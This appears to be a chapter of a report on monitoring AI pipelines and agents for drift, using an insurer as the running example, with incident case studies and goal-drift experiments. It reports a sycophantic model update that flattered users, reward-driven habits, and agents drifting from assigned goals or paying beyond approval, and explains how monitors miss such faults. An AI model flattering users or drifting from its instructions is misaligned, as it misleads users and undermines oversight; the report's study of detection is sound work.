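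*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes fallback methods as predefined safety nets for critical errors, missing data and crashes. Canada's directive on automated decisions, quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), requires contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system is unavailable. The insurer also needs a fallback for when the pipeline runs normally but gives wrong answers, and the owner has to activate it because no error message will. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) adds another case to plan for, in which the supplier goes out of business and technical support ends.

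Limiting harm includes correcting letters that customers have already received. If the last good measurement was eight days ago, the insurer has sent about 4,000 letters since then. Staff can use the traces to find the letters that relied on the faulty clause and correct those first.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

The scores for retrieval and drafting narrow the problem to one stage of the pipeline. A dated list of changes can narrow it further, if it covers every edit to the prompt, the clause set, the search software and the judge. If flood drafts got worse on Tuesday afternoon and someone had imported new clauses that morning, the import is the obvious first thing to check.

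Comparing groups of users can help when the change was gradual. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company did not find this especially alarming, but the mentions became more frequent with GPT-5.4. When staff divided the traffic by the personality that users had chosen, the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

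This happened because the training reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with such creatures in them. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning goblins. This habit was mostly harmless, but a slow change in the tone of insurance refusals could spread in the same way, and the previous version might also have the fault by the time anyone noticed.

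When the cause is clear, the insurer should change one thing at a time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that retraining a model too often can destabilise it, while updating it too rarely lets its performance decay. The insurer doesn't train its model, but editing its prompt too often causes a related problem. Reviewing a sample of 390 drafts takes eight days, so the insurer can't fully test a prompt in use if it replaces that prompt after five.

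The retest should use the same 500 questions as the original review, plus the letters that revealed the fault. Those letters should stay in the test set permanently. The insurer should compare the results with the baseline from approval as well as with the previous version. Five updates that each lowered the supported share by one percentage point would take it from 96% to 91%, though no single drop would look serious.

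### When a change needs a new review

A fix that restores the behaviour the insurer approved usually needs only a retest. A change needs a new review when it makes part of the original approval out of date, such as the permitted use, the list of harms or the baseline.

| Change | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| Return to an approved version, with the same policy terms and type of customer | Rerun the stored questions; the owner signs |
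| Corrected clause, prompt or search setting | Rerun the stored questions and the letters that failed; a second person approves |
| New model | Repeat the tests and the pilot, and set a new baseline |
| New use, or sending replies without a clerk | Full review, starting again from the harms |
| No explanation after five working days | Full review of the current system, with the harm limits still in place |

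In an emergency, the owner may have to approve a fix within the hour. That approval should expire after a few days unless the full retest supports it. Otherwise, temporary fixes will become permanent without review.

The 2021 framework for health systems also suggests "sunset" clauses for changing systems that nobody can monitor, so that their licences soon expire and they must be validated again. A yearly expiry would be useful even for a well-monitored system, because it would force a review of gradual changes, like the goblins, that might otherwise never trigger one.

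### A clinical note system that tested every version

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has run much of this cycle on a live system. The company, Canvas Medical, sells software for electronic health records (EHRs). Its Hyperscribe tool listens to a consultation and updates the patient's chart. It turns audio into a transcript, the transcript into instructions, the instructions into structured fields, and the fields into commands. The company calls it an agent, but it is closer to a bounded pipeline because it always follows these four stages and can issue only predefined commands. Some of those commands are still consequential, such as the one that creates a medication order.

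For the tests, the company assembled 823 cases. Of these, 736 came from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides, two for each case. For each guide, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then listed what a good note should contain and gave each item a weight. A language model used the guide to score each of the two notes three times. The guide counted as valid only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

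This rule removes guides that cannot separate good notes from bad ones, but it also favours differences that a language model can detect. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without a difference". Others found it hard to turn treatment plans into scoring items, although a mistake in a plan could matter more than one in the summary.

Each version then wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. A quarter of the notes scored below the figure in the last column.

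| Version | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| New data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Latest underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple stages | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Almost all of the rise from 84% to 95% came when the company switched to newer models. The three earlier rounds of engineering barely changed the median, though the last one raised the scores of the weakest notes. Shah and colleagues accept that the models probably contributed more than the prompts did.

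The tests were still useful for approving changes. The sixth version cut running costs by an estimated 20–30%, and the scores were good evidence that the cheaper models had not made the notes worse. However, the study reports no pass mark and no version that failed, so it is unclear how strict the approval was.

Clinicians left 107 feedback entries on the tool between September and December 2025. One clinician wrote that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Engineers used the logs to trace the error to the second stage, where the prompt gave vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt and changed the transcription provider. Only two more such reports followed, but nobody can tell which change helped more. Other entries concerned faults that the scoring guides could not detect, such as a recording that users could not stop while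 it was paused.

Error reports fell from 79% of the feedback in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 14 entries in September and 20 in December. The feedback came from early adopters, who may have learned to work around the faults or stopped reporting them. The study had no comparison group of practices that kept the old version, so the effect of the fixes cannot be separated from the effects of users' growing experience or newer models.

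Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical as employees or contractors, and the other five were among the clinicians who evaluated the notes. The company also paid for the study, which covers one product in one record system. In one of the study's examples of an unsolved problem, data from one patient had contaminated another's, and the cause was unclear. This is more worrying than the averages, and under the insurer's plan one such case would have stopped the system. The study doesn't describe how the company protected patients while it investigated.

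The computing cost 25,334 dollars, or roughly 3,600 dollars per version, nearly all of it for writing and scoring about 57,000 notes. The clinicians spent 919 hours over five months. Their time was worth about 92,000 dollars, based on the rate of roughly 100 dollars an hour implied by the study's figures, which is more than three times the cost of the computing. Writing one note per case instead of ten would cut the computing cost to about 360 dollars per version but would give less information about how much the notes vary.

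### An update that passed its tests

An approval can go wrong even when the tests look good, as happened with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

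The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's use at 500 million people a week, so a very large number of conversations had taken place before even the first fix.

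Before release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the stored tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk, though none of its release tests measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

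Those figures were less independent of the training than they looked. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial with users also relied partly on such ratings. If people tend to reward agreement, that bias could affect both the training and the trial. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it adjusted its prompt to reduce clerks' corrections and then approved the new prompt because corrections had fallen.

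OpenAI's written specification had an entire section against sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025), but no release test enforced it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle changes. The insurer can easily adopt the promise to let behaviour problems block a launch. If an experienced clerk thinks the new drafts sound wrong, the owner can delay the release for a day while colleagues compare 50 old and new drafts without knowing which is which.

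### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic's three overlapping faults of August and September 2025 were in the systems that run the model, while the model itself had not changed.

| Fault | What went wrong | Start | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own and Google's platforms by 16 September |
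| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token | 25–26 August | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to the way servers shared traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far worse results than average. About 30% of the people using the company's coding tool had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

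Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The evaluations were noisy, and the model often recovered from single mistakes, which hid the damage. Symptoms also differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The insurer's own logs will need similar data protection, which will restrict access in the same way.

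In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a problem related to the token fault. In August, believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround and exposed the deeper bug behind the fault. A dated change log would therefore need to record why each workaround exists, as well as when it was added or removed.

A customer's own tests might not have caught the routing fault early either. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, it would have sent about four of the insurer's 500 weekly questions to the wrong servers, and some of those might still have been answered correctly. At 16%, it would have sent about 80, enough for a fall in quality to show.

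Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality checks on the live service, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. According to its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic deployed its mitigations on 12 September but kept the incident open until 17 September. The insurer should likewise keep an alarm open until a fresh sample shows that the fix has worked.

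### A similar failure in 2026

The three product changes behind the complaints about Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026 each got through the company's checks for a different reason.

On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, but it judged the extra speed to be worth the loss. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. No detection method would have helped, because the company had seen the loss and misjudged how much it mattered to users.

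The faulty update that kept clearing old reasoning went out on 26 March. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use at the company. Only sessions left idle triggered the fault, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company fixed the fault on 10 April.

After weeks of testing found no decline, the company added a prompt instruction on 16 April that limited the length of answers. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

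Anthropic responded by having more staff use the exact public version, testing every system prompt change on each model, and releasing riskier changes gradually. It also said that specific, reproducible reports from users had allowed it to find the faults. The continuous checks it had promised in 2025 were for the service that runs its models, which the changes that caused the faults did not affect. The insurer should therefore test the complete pipeline that clerks use as well as the underlying model.

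The insurer can also copy the gradual release by giving a new prompt to two clerks first, and to the rest only after those two have produced a full sample for review.

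## Why the same checks can miss drift in an agent

The insurer's pipeline only drafts a letter about the wet cellar, but its agent settles the whole claim, which may take 50 steps in a difficult case. The simplest way to monitor the agent would be to run the pipeline's checks on every step. These would check that each tool call has the right format, that the agent has permission for the action, and that the sources support what it writes.

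These checks still catch the faults they caught in the pipeline, but an agent can also go wrong in the order of its steps, in what it carries over from one claim to the next, and in records that no text check covers. Researchers have paid little attention to changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* maps 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and counts 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether a system stays valid over time.

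### A claim in which every step passes

Suppose a customer sends a plumber's invoice for €1,900 on Monday, hears nothing, and sends it again on Thursday. The agent pays the first copy on Friday morning, then treats the second as a new invoice and pays that too. Each payment matches an invoice and is below the agent's €5,000 limit, so both pass the checks. Only a comparison of the two payments reveals the mistake.

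Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give a similar example from banking. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid notice. Software that checks each request separately would allow all five. Marín and Chaudhary describe a system for detecting such patterns but leave measuring its performance to later work.

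The insurer should write an exact rule to block duplicate invoices. But someone has to think of each harmful sequence of steps in advance, and an agent that chooses its own steps has far more of these sequences than a pipeline does. Drift can also consist of many small steps that each look sensible. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as hard to detect in real time because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

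An agent's message can be accurate even when the agent has done the wrong thing. The customer may have changed banks in March, while the agent took the account number from an old claim file. A groundedness check would pass the sentence "We have paid €1,900", which is true, but the money has gone to the wrong account. Checking the letter covered almost everything the pipeline did, because the letter was its only output, but for the agent someone also has to check the payment system and the claim record. Naveed and colleagues add that a final response can hide invalid arguments in a tool call, or a task that the agent only partly completed.

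*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on financial institutions, also warns that an agent's outputs can keep the same distribution while the reasoning behind them changes. For example, the insurer's agent might refuse 8% of claims in both spring and autumn. In spring it refuses them because the policy excludes the loss, but by autumn it refuses them because customers were slow to upload a document. The refusal rate is the same, but some customers with valid claims are now not being paid.

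### How small errors add up over 50 steps

If each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For a claim of 50 steps:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

When the agent's share of bad steps rises from 1% to 2%, the share of claims without an error falls from 61% to 36%. An alarm set at 3% bad steps would not go off. In a pipeline with three steps, the same change would lower the success rate only from 97% to 94%, so a threshold that suits the pipeline can be far too high for the agent.

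By the sample-size formula used earlier for drafts, checking the outcomes of about 25 finished claims would give staff an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Of 25 claims, they would expect about 15 to be right before the change and nine after it.

The checks raise no alert partly because of the threshold. If people graded single steps without making mistakes, about 790 steps, or 16 runs, would be enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. But the insurer would more likely use a model judge. With the judge from the earlier example, which catches 80% of bad outputs and passes 95% of good ones, the same increase in errors would raise the share of flagged steps only from 5.75% to 6.5%. Detecting that would take about 6,200 steps, or 124 runs.

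Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate has fallen to *s*:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs have failed by step 69, and at 98%, by step 34. Small improvements also have a large effect. At 99.9%, an agent's success rate would not fall to half until step 693. The insurer would need about that accuracy for 95% of its 50-step claims to be free of errors.

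Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to data from the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute explained the results fairly well. On this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

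The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates the fraction at between a sixth and a quarter. An insurer that wants reliable work should therefore give an agent tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time.

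### Where the independence assumption fails

The calculation above is a starting point, because real errors depend on one another. Suppose all the agent's errors fall in the most difficult tenth of claims, where 20% of steps go wrong. The average step error rate is still 2%, but at least 90% of claims are free of errors instead of 36%. The insurer therefore can't use the step error rate alone to work out how many claims succeed.

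Differences in task difficulty also make it hard to tell how an agent's failure rate changes during a run. By 2026, Ord had changed position and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to tell whether this is true. Agents tend to fail sooner on harder tasks, so the runs that last longest tend to be on easier ones. The overall failure rate can therefore seem to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task.

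Zhao tested the same steps in a short task and a long one. Each task was a chain of small sums, each using the previous result, and the first 24 steps were identical in both versions. One model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when they were part of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task.

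The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The models tested were small open models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to insurance claims. The result is still a good reason to include the longest claim files in the tests before release, because step accuracy on short files could overstate accuracy on long ones.

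Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more they planted, the less accurate the models became at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too.

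Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not have this problem, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. The insurer's agent cannot always ignore its earlier answers, because it cannot tell from the customer's letters what it has already paid.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated three parts of a simple 400-step bookkeeping task. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, had to count the records, process each one, and recognise any it had seen before. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but it wrongly reported a new record as a repeat once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases after it. An agent with the same weakness might reject a genuine second invoice near the end of a long claim, with little change in its overall accuracy.

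Serval also added 10 to the counter partway through the task, and the wrong value persisted in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true value came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. The reminder came from outside the model. The insurer could likewise have software check the official record before each payment and give the model the amount already paid.

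Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes. An agent that requests the wrong policy may see that the name doesn't match and request the right one. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating a failed action. The table shows how much correcting mistakes matters for a 50-step claim, still assuming that errors are independent.

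| Steps that go wrong | Share of errors the agent repairs | Claims that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 61% |
| 2% | None | 36% |
| 1% | Three quarters | 88% |
| 2% | Three quarters | 78% |
| 2% | One quarter | 47% |

If the agent repairs three quarters of its errors, doubling the step errors lowers success only from 88% to 78%, and the insurer would need about 70 verified claims to detect the drop. The last two rows are more worrying. The agent makes the same number of mistakes in both, so a count of bad steps would not change, but success falls from 78% to 47% because the agent repairs fewer of them.

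### Inputs that the agent helped to create

Customers decide what to write to the pipeline, and its drafts have little effect on what they write later. The insurer can therefore test separately for changes in inputs and in quality. An agent's later inputs, however, depend on its earlier actions.

Suppose a model update leads the agent to ask for photographs before invoices. Customers send more photographs, and some never send an invoice, so the agent has different documents by step 10. A test for changed inputs would raise an alarm even though the customers and their losses have not changed. From the logs of step 10 alone, nobody could tell whether the customers or the agent had changed.

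Replaying old cases, as the insurer does every week for the pipeline, is also less useful for an agent. The insurer could replay an old claim from step 10, but the agent's new version might never have reached that point. If the replay starts from the first message, the agent may ask a question the real customer never got, and someone has to invent an answer. A simulated customer can supply one, but the results then depend partly on the simulation.

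The insurer can still track the customers' first messages, which arrive before the agent has done anything. If those haven't changed but the documents at step 10 have, the agent or one of its tools is the more likely cause.

Agents also seldom repeat the same sequence of tool calls, which makes a baseline hard to form. An agent that takes 20 steps, with three reasonable choices at each, has about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Two good runs on the same claim can therefore look quite different, so a new sequence is not evidence of drift.

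Narayanan and Nagaraj would require at least 500 recorded reasoning paths before a high-risk agent is deployed. In their simulation, they tested a common way of setting the alarm by comparing two halves of the baseline data, and it flagged roughly 90% of high-risk agents that had not drifted. The insurer will find it easier to form a baseline for results, such as the share of claims that a second clerk would have settled the same way, because results fall into a few categories whatever route the agent took.

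### Drift within a single run

An agent may also drift from its assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment firm. They told a model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the model bought and sold shares. News stories and emails pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

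The drift score for the model's purchases compares the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal with the share in a run without this pressure:

$$\text{Drift} = \text{share without pressure} - \text{share under pressure}$$

If the model invested 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means the model did not drift.

Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random variations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Explicitly telling the model that this was its only goal greatly reduced drift, and the insurer can easily do the same.

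The models did worse when they had to follow a temporary goal and then return to the original one. The insurer might do this to its agent after a storm by telling it to pay small claims without photographs until the end of the month. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

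Models were generally worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares after the switch but didn't sell enough of the old ones. The insurer's agent could similarly start asking for photographs again on the first of the month but leave the unfinished storm claims on the quick route. Every new action would look correct because the fault would be something the agent hadn't done.

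Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the customer-style messages from that phase but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

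Newer models did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-step version with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the models had drift scores close to zero except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison.

The result changed when Menon and colleagues gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

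Another experiment used a simulated emergency room, with five runs per test instead of ten. The models were assigned to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most recovered well from the bad history, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. A model that switched to treating the sickest first got a high drift score, though many people would prefer its decisions. The score measures how far a model departs from its instructions, so someone still has to judge whether the instructions were good.

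As of December 2026, these models are about a year old. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on building 108 computer games from written specifications. A run took about 1,000 model calls on average, and the longest took 14,407. The development logs show that the agents rarely lost track of the goal.

That is strong evidence that long runs do not inevitably lead to goal drift, although nobody was pressing these agents to do something else. Keeping the goal was not enough to do the job well, as the best set-up scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the games met their specifications. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) similarly found that preserving progress and finishing the work remained a main difficulty for 15 frontier models on 77 long tasks.

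Even with a full trace, it can be hard to decide whether a change counts as drift. After a flood, the agent might stop asking for original receipts because customers have lost them. This could be sensible, or it could make fraud easier. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no standard way to separate acceptable adaptation from goal drift. The insurer has to write down which requirements the agent may relax, and when, before it can use monitoring to tell the two apart.

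### Drift from one run to the next

An agent with memory can carry a mistake into later claims. Suppose it misreads a policy in March and saves the note "Basic cover excludes cellar floods". In April it finds the note, refuses a similar claim, and records the refusal as another example. A groundedness check that counts the agent's notes as source text will pass each refusal, because the note supports it.

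Tests before release usually start with an empty memory, so they would miss this. The insurer could rerun its test claims with a copy of the memory the agent has built up in use. If the results are worse than with an empty memory, the notes are the likely cause. The insurer should also require the agent to cite the policy itself in every refusal.

Tools and outside systems can also change between runs. For example, a service that estimates repair costs might start leaving tax out of its prices. Customers would then receive too little, even though the agent, its prompt and its model had not changed. Tests that use stored responses from the old service would still pass. Ordinary software often stops with an error when a field disappears or changes its name, but an agent may guess what the new field means and carry on. The insurer should test each important tool with a few cases whose answers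 it knows, such as a standard repair with an agreed price.

A pipeline also faces this risk, as the outdated policy clauses showed, but on a smaller scale. The insurer controls the clause set, while its agent may depend on a bank, several repair firms and a weather service, none of which has any reason to announce a small change.

### Drift among several agents

The insurer might divide the claim between an agent that summarises the customer's documents, one that assesses the loss and one that pays. Suppose the summaries become shorter after a model update and no longer mention that a customer disputes the date of the damage. What remains in the summary is accurate. The assessing agent reasons correctly from what it receives, and the paying agent pays the approved amount. The customer gets the wrong decision even though all three agents would pass their own tests.

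Narayanan and Nagaraj describe this as a gap in how banks manage model risk, because the usual rules cover each model separately. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, and the other ten kept running. The system was designed to do this, so the result isn't evidence of how errors spread in practice, but it does show why the insurer needs a record of which agents rely on which others. Without that record, nobody would know which claims to recheck after finding the fault in the summaries.

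The experiments by Menon and colleagues also apply when a company saves money by having a cheap model start a task and a better one finish it. If the better model receives the full history, it may also inherit the drift, so its good results when working alone are not enough to approve the combination. Passing on a short record of verified facts might be safer than the whole conversation, but only if the record leaves out nothing important.

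*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates 847 workflows to study groups of agents over longer periods, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the simulation, systems that had drifted succeeded on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative drop of 42%. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they can't show how often or how soon real agents drift.

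The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted systems into drifted and stable using an index of 12 measures, including how often people had to intervene and how often the agents agreed. The drifted systems needed three times as many interventions and had almost six times as many conflicts. Some of that difference would appear no matter how the simulation worked, because Rath had sorted the systems partly by these behaviors.

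Marín and Chaudhary nonetheless cite the figure of 73 interactions as "observed data" supporting their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations. The insurer should not base a schedule on this figure. Rath's descriptions are more useful than the numbers because they suggest things to look for, such as an agent that sends most of the work to one other agent and too little to the specialists.

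### How far better models and tighter limits help

Better models help with some of this. The newer models resisted pressure that had affected the older ones, reasoning reduced the effect of past mistakes, and current agents can keep to a goal for a thousand calls. For an insurer with a good model and a clear prompt, goal drift may be a smaller risk than a changed tool or a wrong note in memory. For example, if the repair service stops including tax in its prices, even a better model can't detect the change from a price that still looks plausible.

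The insurer can also make the agent more like a pipeline. An agent limited to three tools and five steps has only 243 possible tool sequences, which staff could group and review. At 98% accuracy per step, a five-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. If the agent starts every claim with an empty memory, old notes can't affect new claims, though it may have to ask customers for the same information again. If the agent can only propose payments, a clerk can stop a wrong one before the money is sent.

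Short runs help only if something checks the work between them. If an agent splits a claim into ten runs of five steps, each with about a 90% chance of success, the chance that it handles the whole claim correctly is 36%, the same as before. The insurer should therefore divide a claim at points where the result is easy to verify, for example after the agent has collected the documents and before it pays.

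Verified outcomes are the best way to deal with the countless sequences of steps an agent could take, because the checker doesn't need to know which one the agent should have followed. But verifying them takes a lot of staff time. If a senior clerk needs two hours to settle a claim again from the original documents, 25 claims take 50 hours. The result also comes after the agent has acted, when the insurer may already have paid the wrong person, and it doesn't show which step failed. It would also miss an agent that reached the right payment after looking through another customer's file. The insurer should use verified outcomes to decide whether the agent has got worse, and keep the checks on single steps for blocking forbidden actions and finding the cause.

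## How to monitor an agent's whole run

To judge how its agent handled a claim, the insurer needs a complete trace of the run, in order. The trace starts with the instruction, the versions of the model and prompt, and the identity the agent acted under, with its permissions. It then records each tool call with its arguments and result, everything the agent read from memory or wrote to it, and each human approval, including what the approver saw. It ends with the state of the outside systems after the run, such as the payment record and the claim file.

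### A trace in which every step passes

The customer with the wet cellar changed banks in March. The agent may pay up to €5,000, but needs a clerk's approval above €1,000.

| Step | What the trace records | Why the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction to settle the claim | The claim is open and the permissions are valid |
| 2 | Reads the policy, which covers floods with a €500 excess | It is the right policy |
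| 3 | Reads its own note from January that the customer's account ends in 207 | The note is about this customer |
| 4 | Receives an invoice for €1,900 and calculates a payment of €1,400 | The sum is right |
| 5 | Asks a clerk to approve €1,400, and the clerk agrees | The clerk has the authority |
| 6 | Receives a second invoice, €600 for drying the cellar, and raises the payment to €2,000 | The policy covers drying, and the sum is right |
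| 7 | Pays €2,000 to the account ending in 207 | The amount is under €5,000 and the claim has an approval |
| 8 | Writes "We have paid €2,000" and closes the claim | The payment record supports the message |
| Final state | €2,000 has gone to account 207, but the customer record has listed account 881 since March | No step check compares the two |

The run fails in two ways. The agent sent the money to an old account, and it paid €2,000 when the clerk had approved €1,400. Comparing the payment with the customer record catches the wrong account but not the unapproved amount, because the insurer does owe €2,000. A rule that the payment must match the approved amount catches the second error, and can do so before the money leaves.

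These checks are limited by what the trace records. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework developed at the bank Barclays that records three types of event: internal ones such as setting a goal or reading memory, actions such as tool calls, and exchanges with people or other agents. What a monitor can record depends on the software the agent runs on. Some agent frameworks expose plans and memory reads, while a simple wrapper around a model's API mostly exposes tool calls.

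The insurer should therefore record payments and approvals in the systems where they happen, rather than rely on the agent's account of them. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, does not accept text in a tool's output as evidence. By the same principle, a customer's letter saying "your colleague has already approved this" would not count as an approval.

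*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a cryptographic signature on every tool call and decision, so that any later change to the record can be detected. A signature doesn't show whether the software failed to record an event. The paper also proposes linking prompts, plans, tool calls and results in a graph, which would let an investigator trace the payment in step 7 back to the note in step 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj want risk staff to be able to access the log without going through the business team that runs the agent. They also suggest keeping the log for as long as the bank keeps its other model records, typically seven years. For the insurer, this would conflict with the time limits on keeping customers' letters.

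### Four methods and what they cost

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the final state | Official records, and the right result from an independent source | Little for software; hours per claim for a clerk | Seconds to days after the run | Passes a right result that the agent reached by a forbidden route |
| Test the order of actions | Live events with their arguments, and written rules | Little computing, but staff must write and update the rules | Almost none, so it can run before an action | Misses anything that no rule covers |
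| Compare with reference runs | Up to several hundred approved runs of the same kind | A new baseline after every model change | Days, until enough new runs arrive | Misses a single bad run, and flags harmless changes |
| Have a model judge read the trace | The whole trace, the policy and the criteria | Tokens for the full trace, sometimes many times over | Seconds to minutes | Misses the error, or blames a later symptom |

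### Verifying the final state

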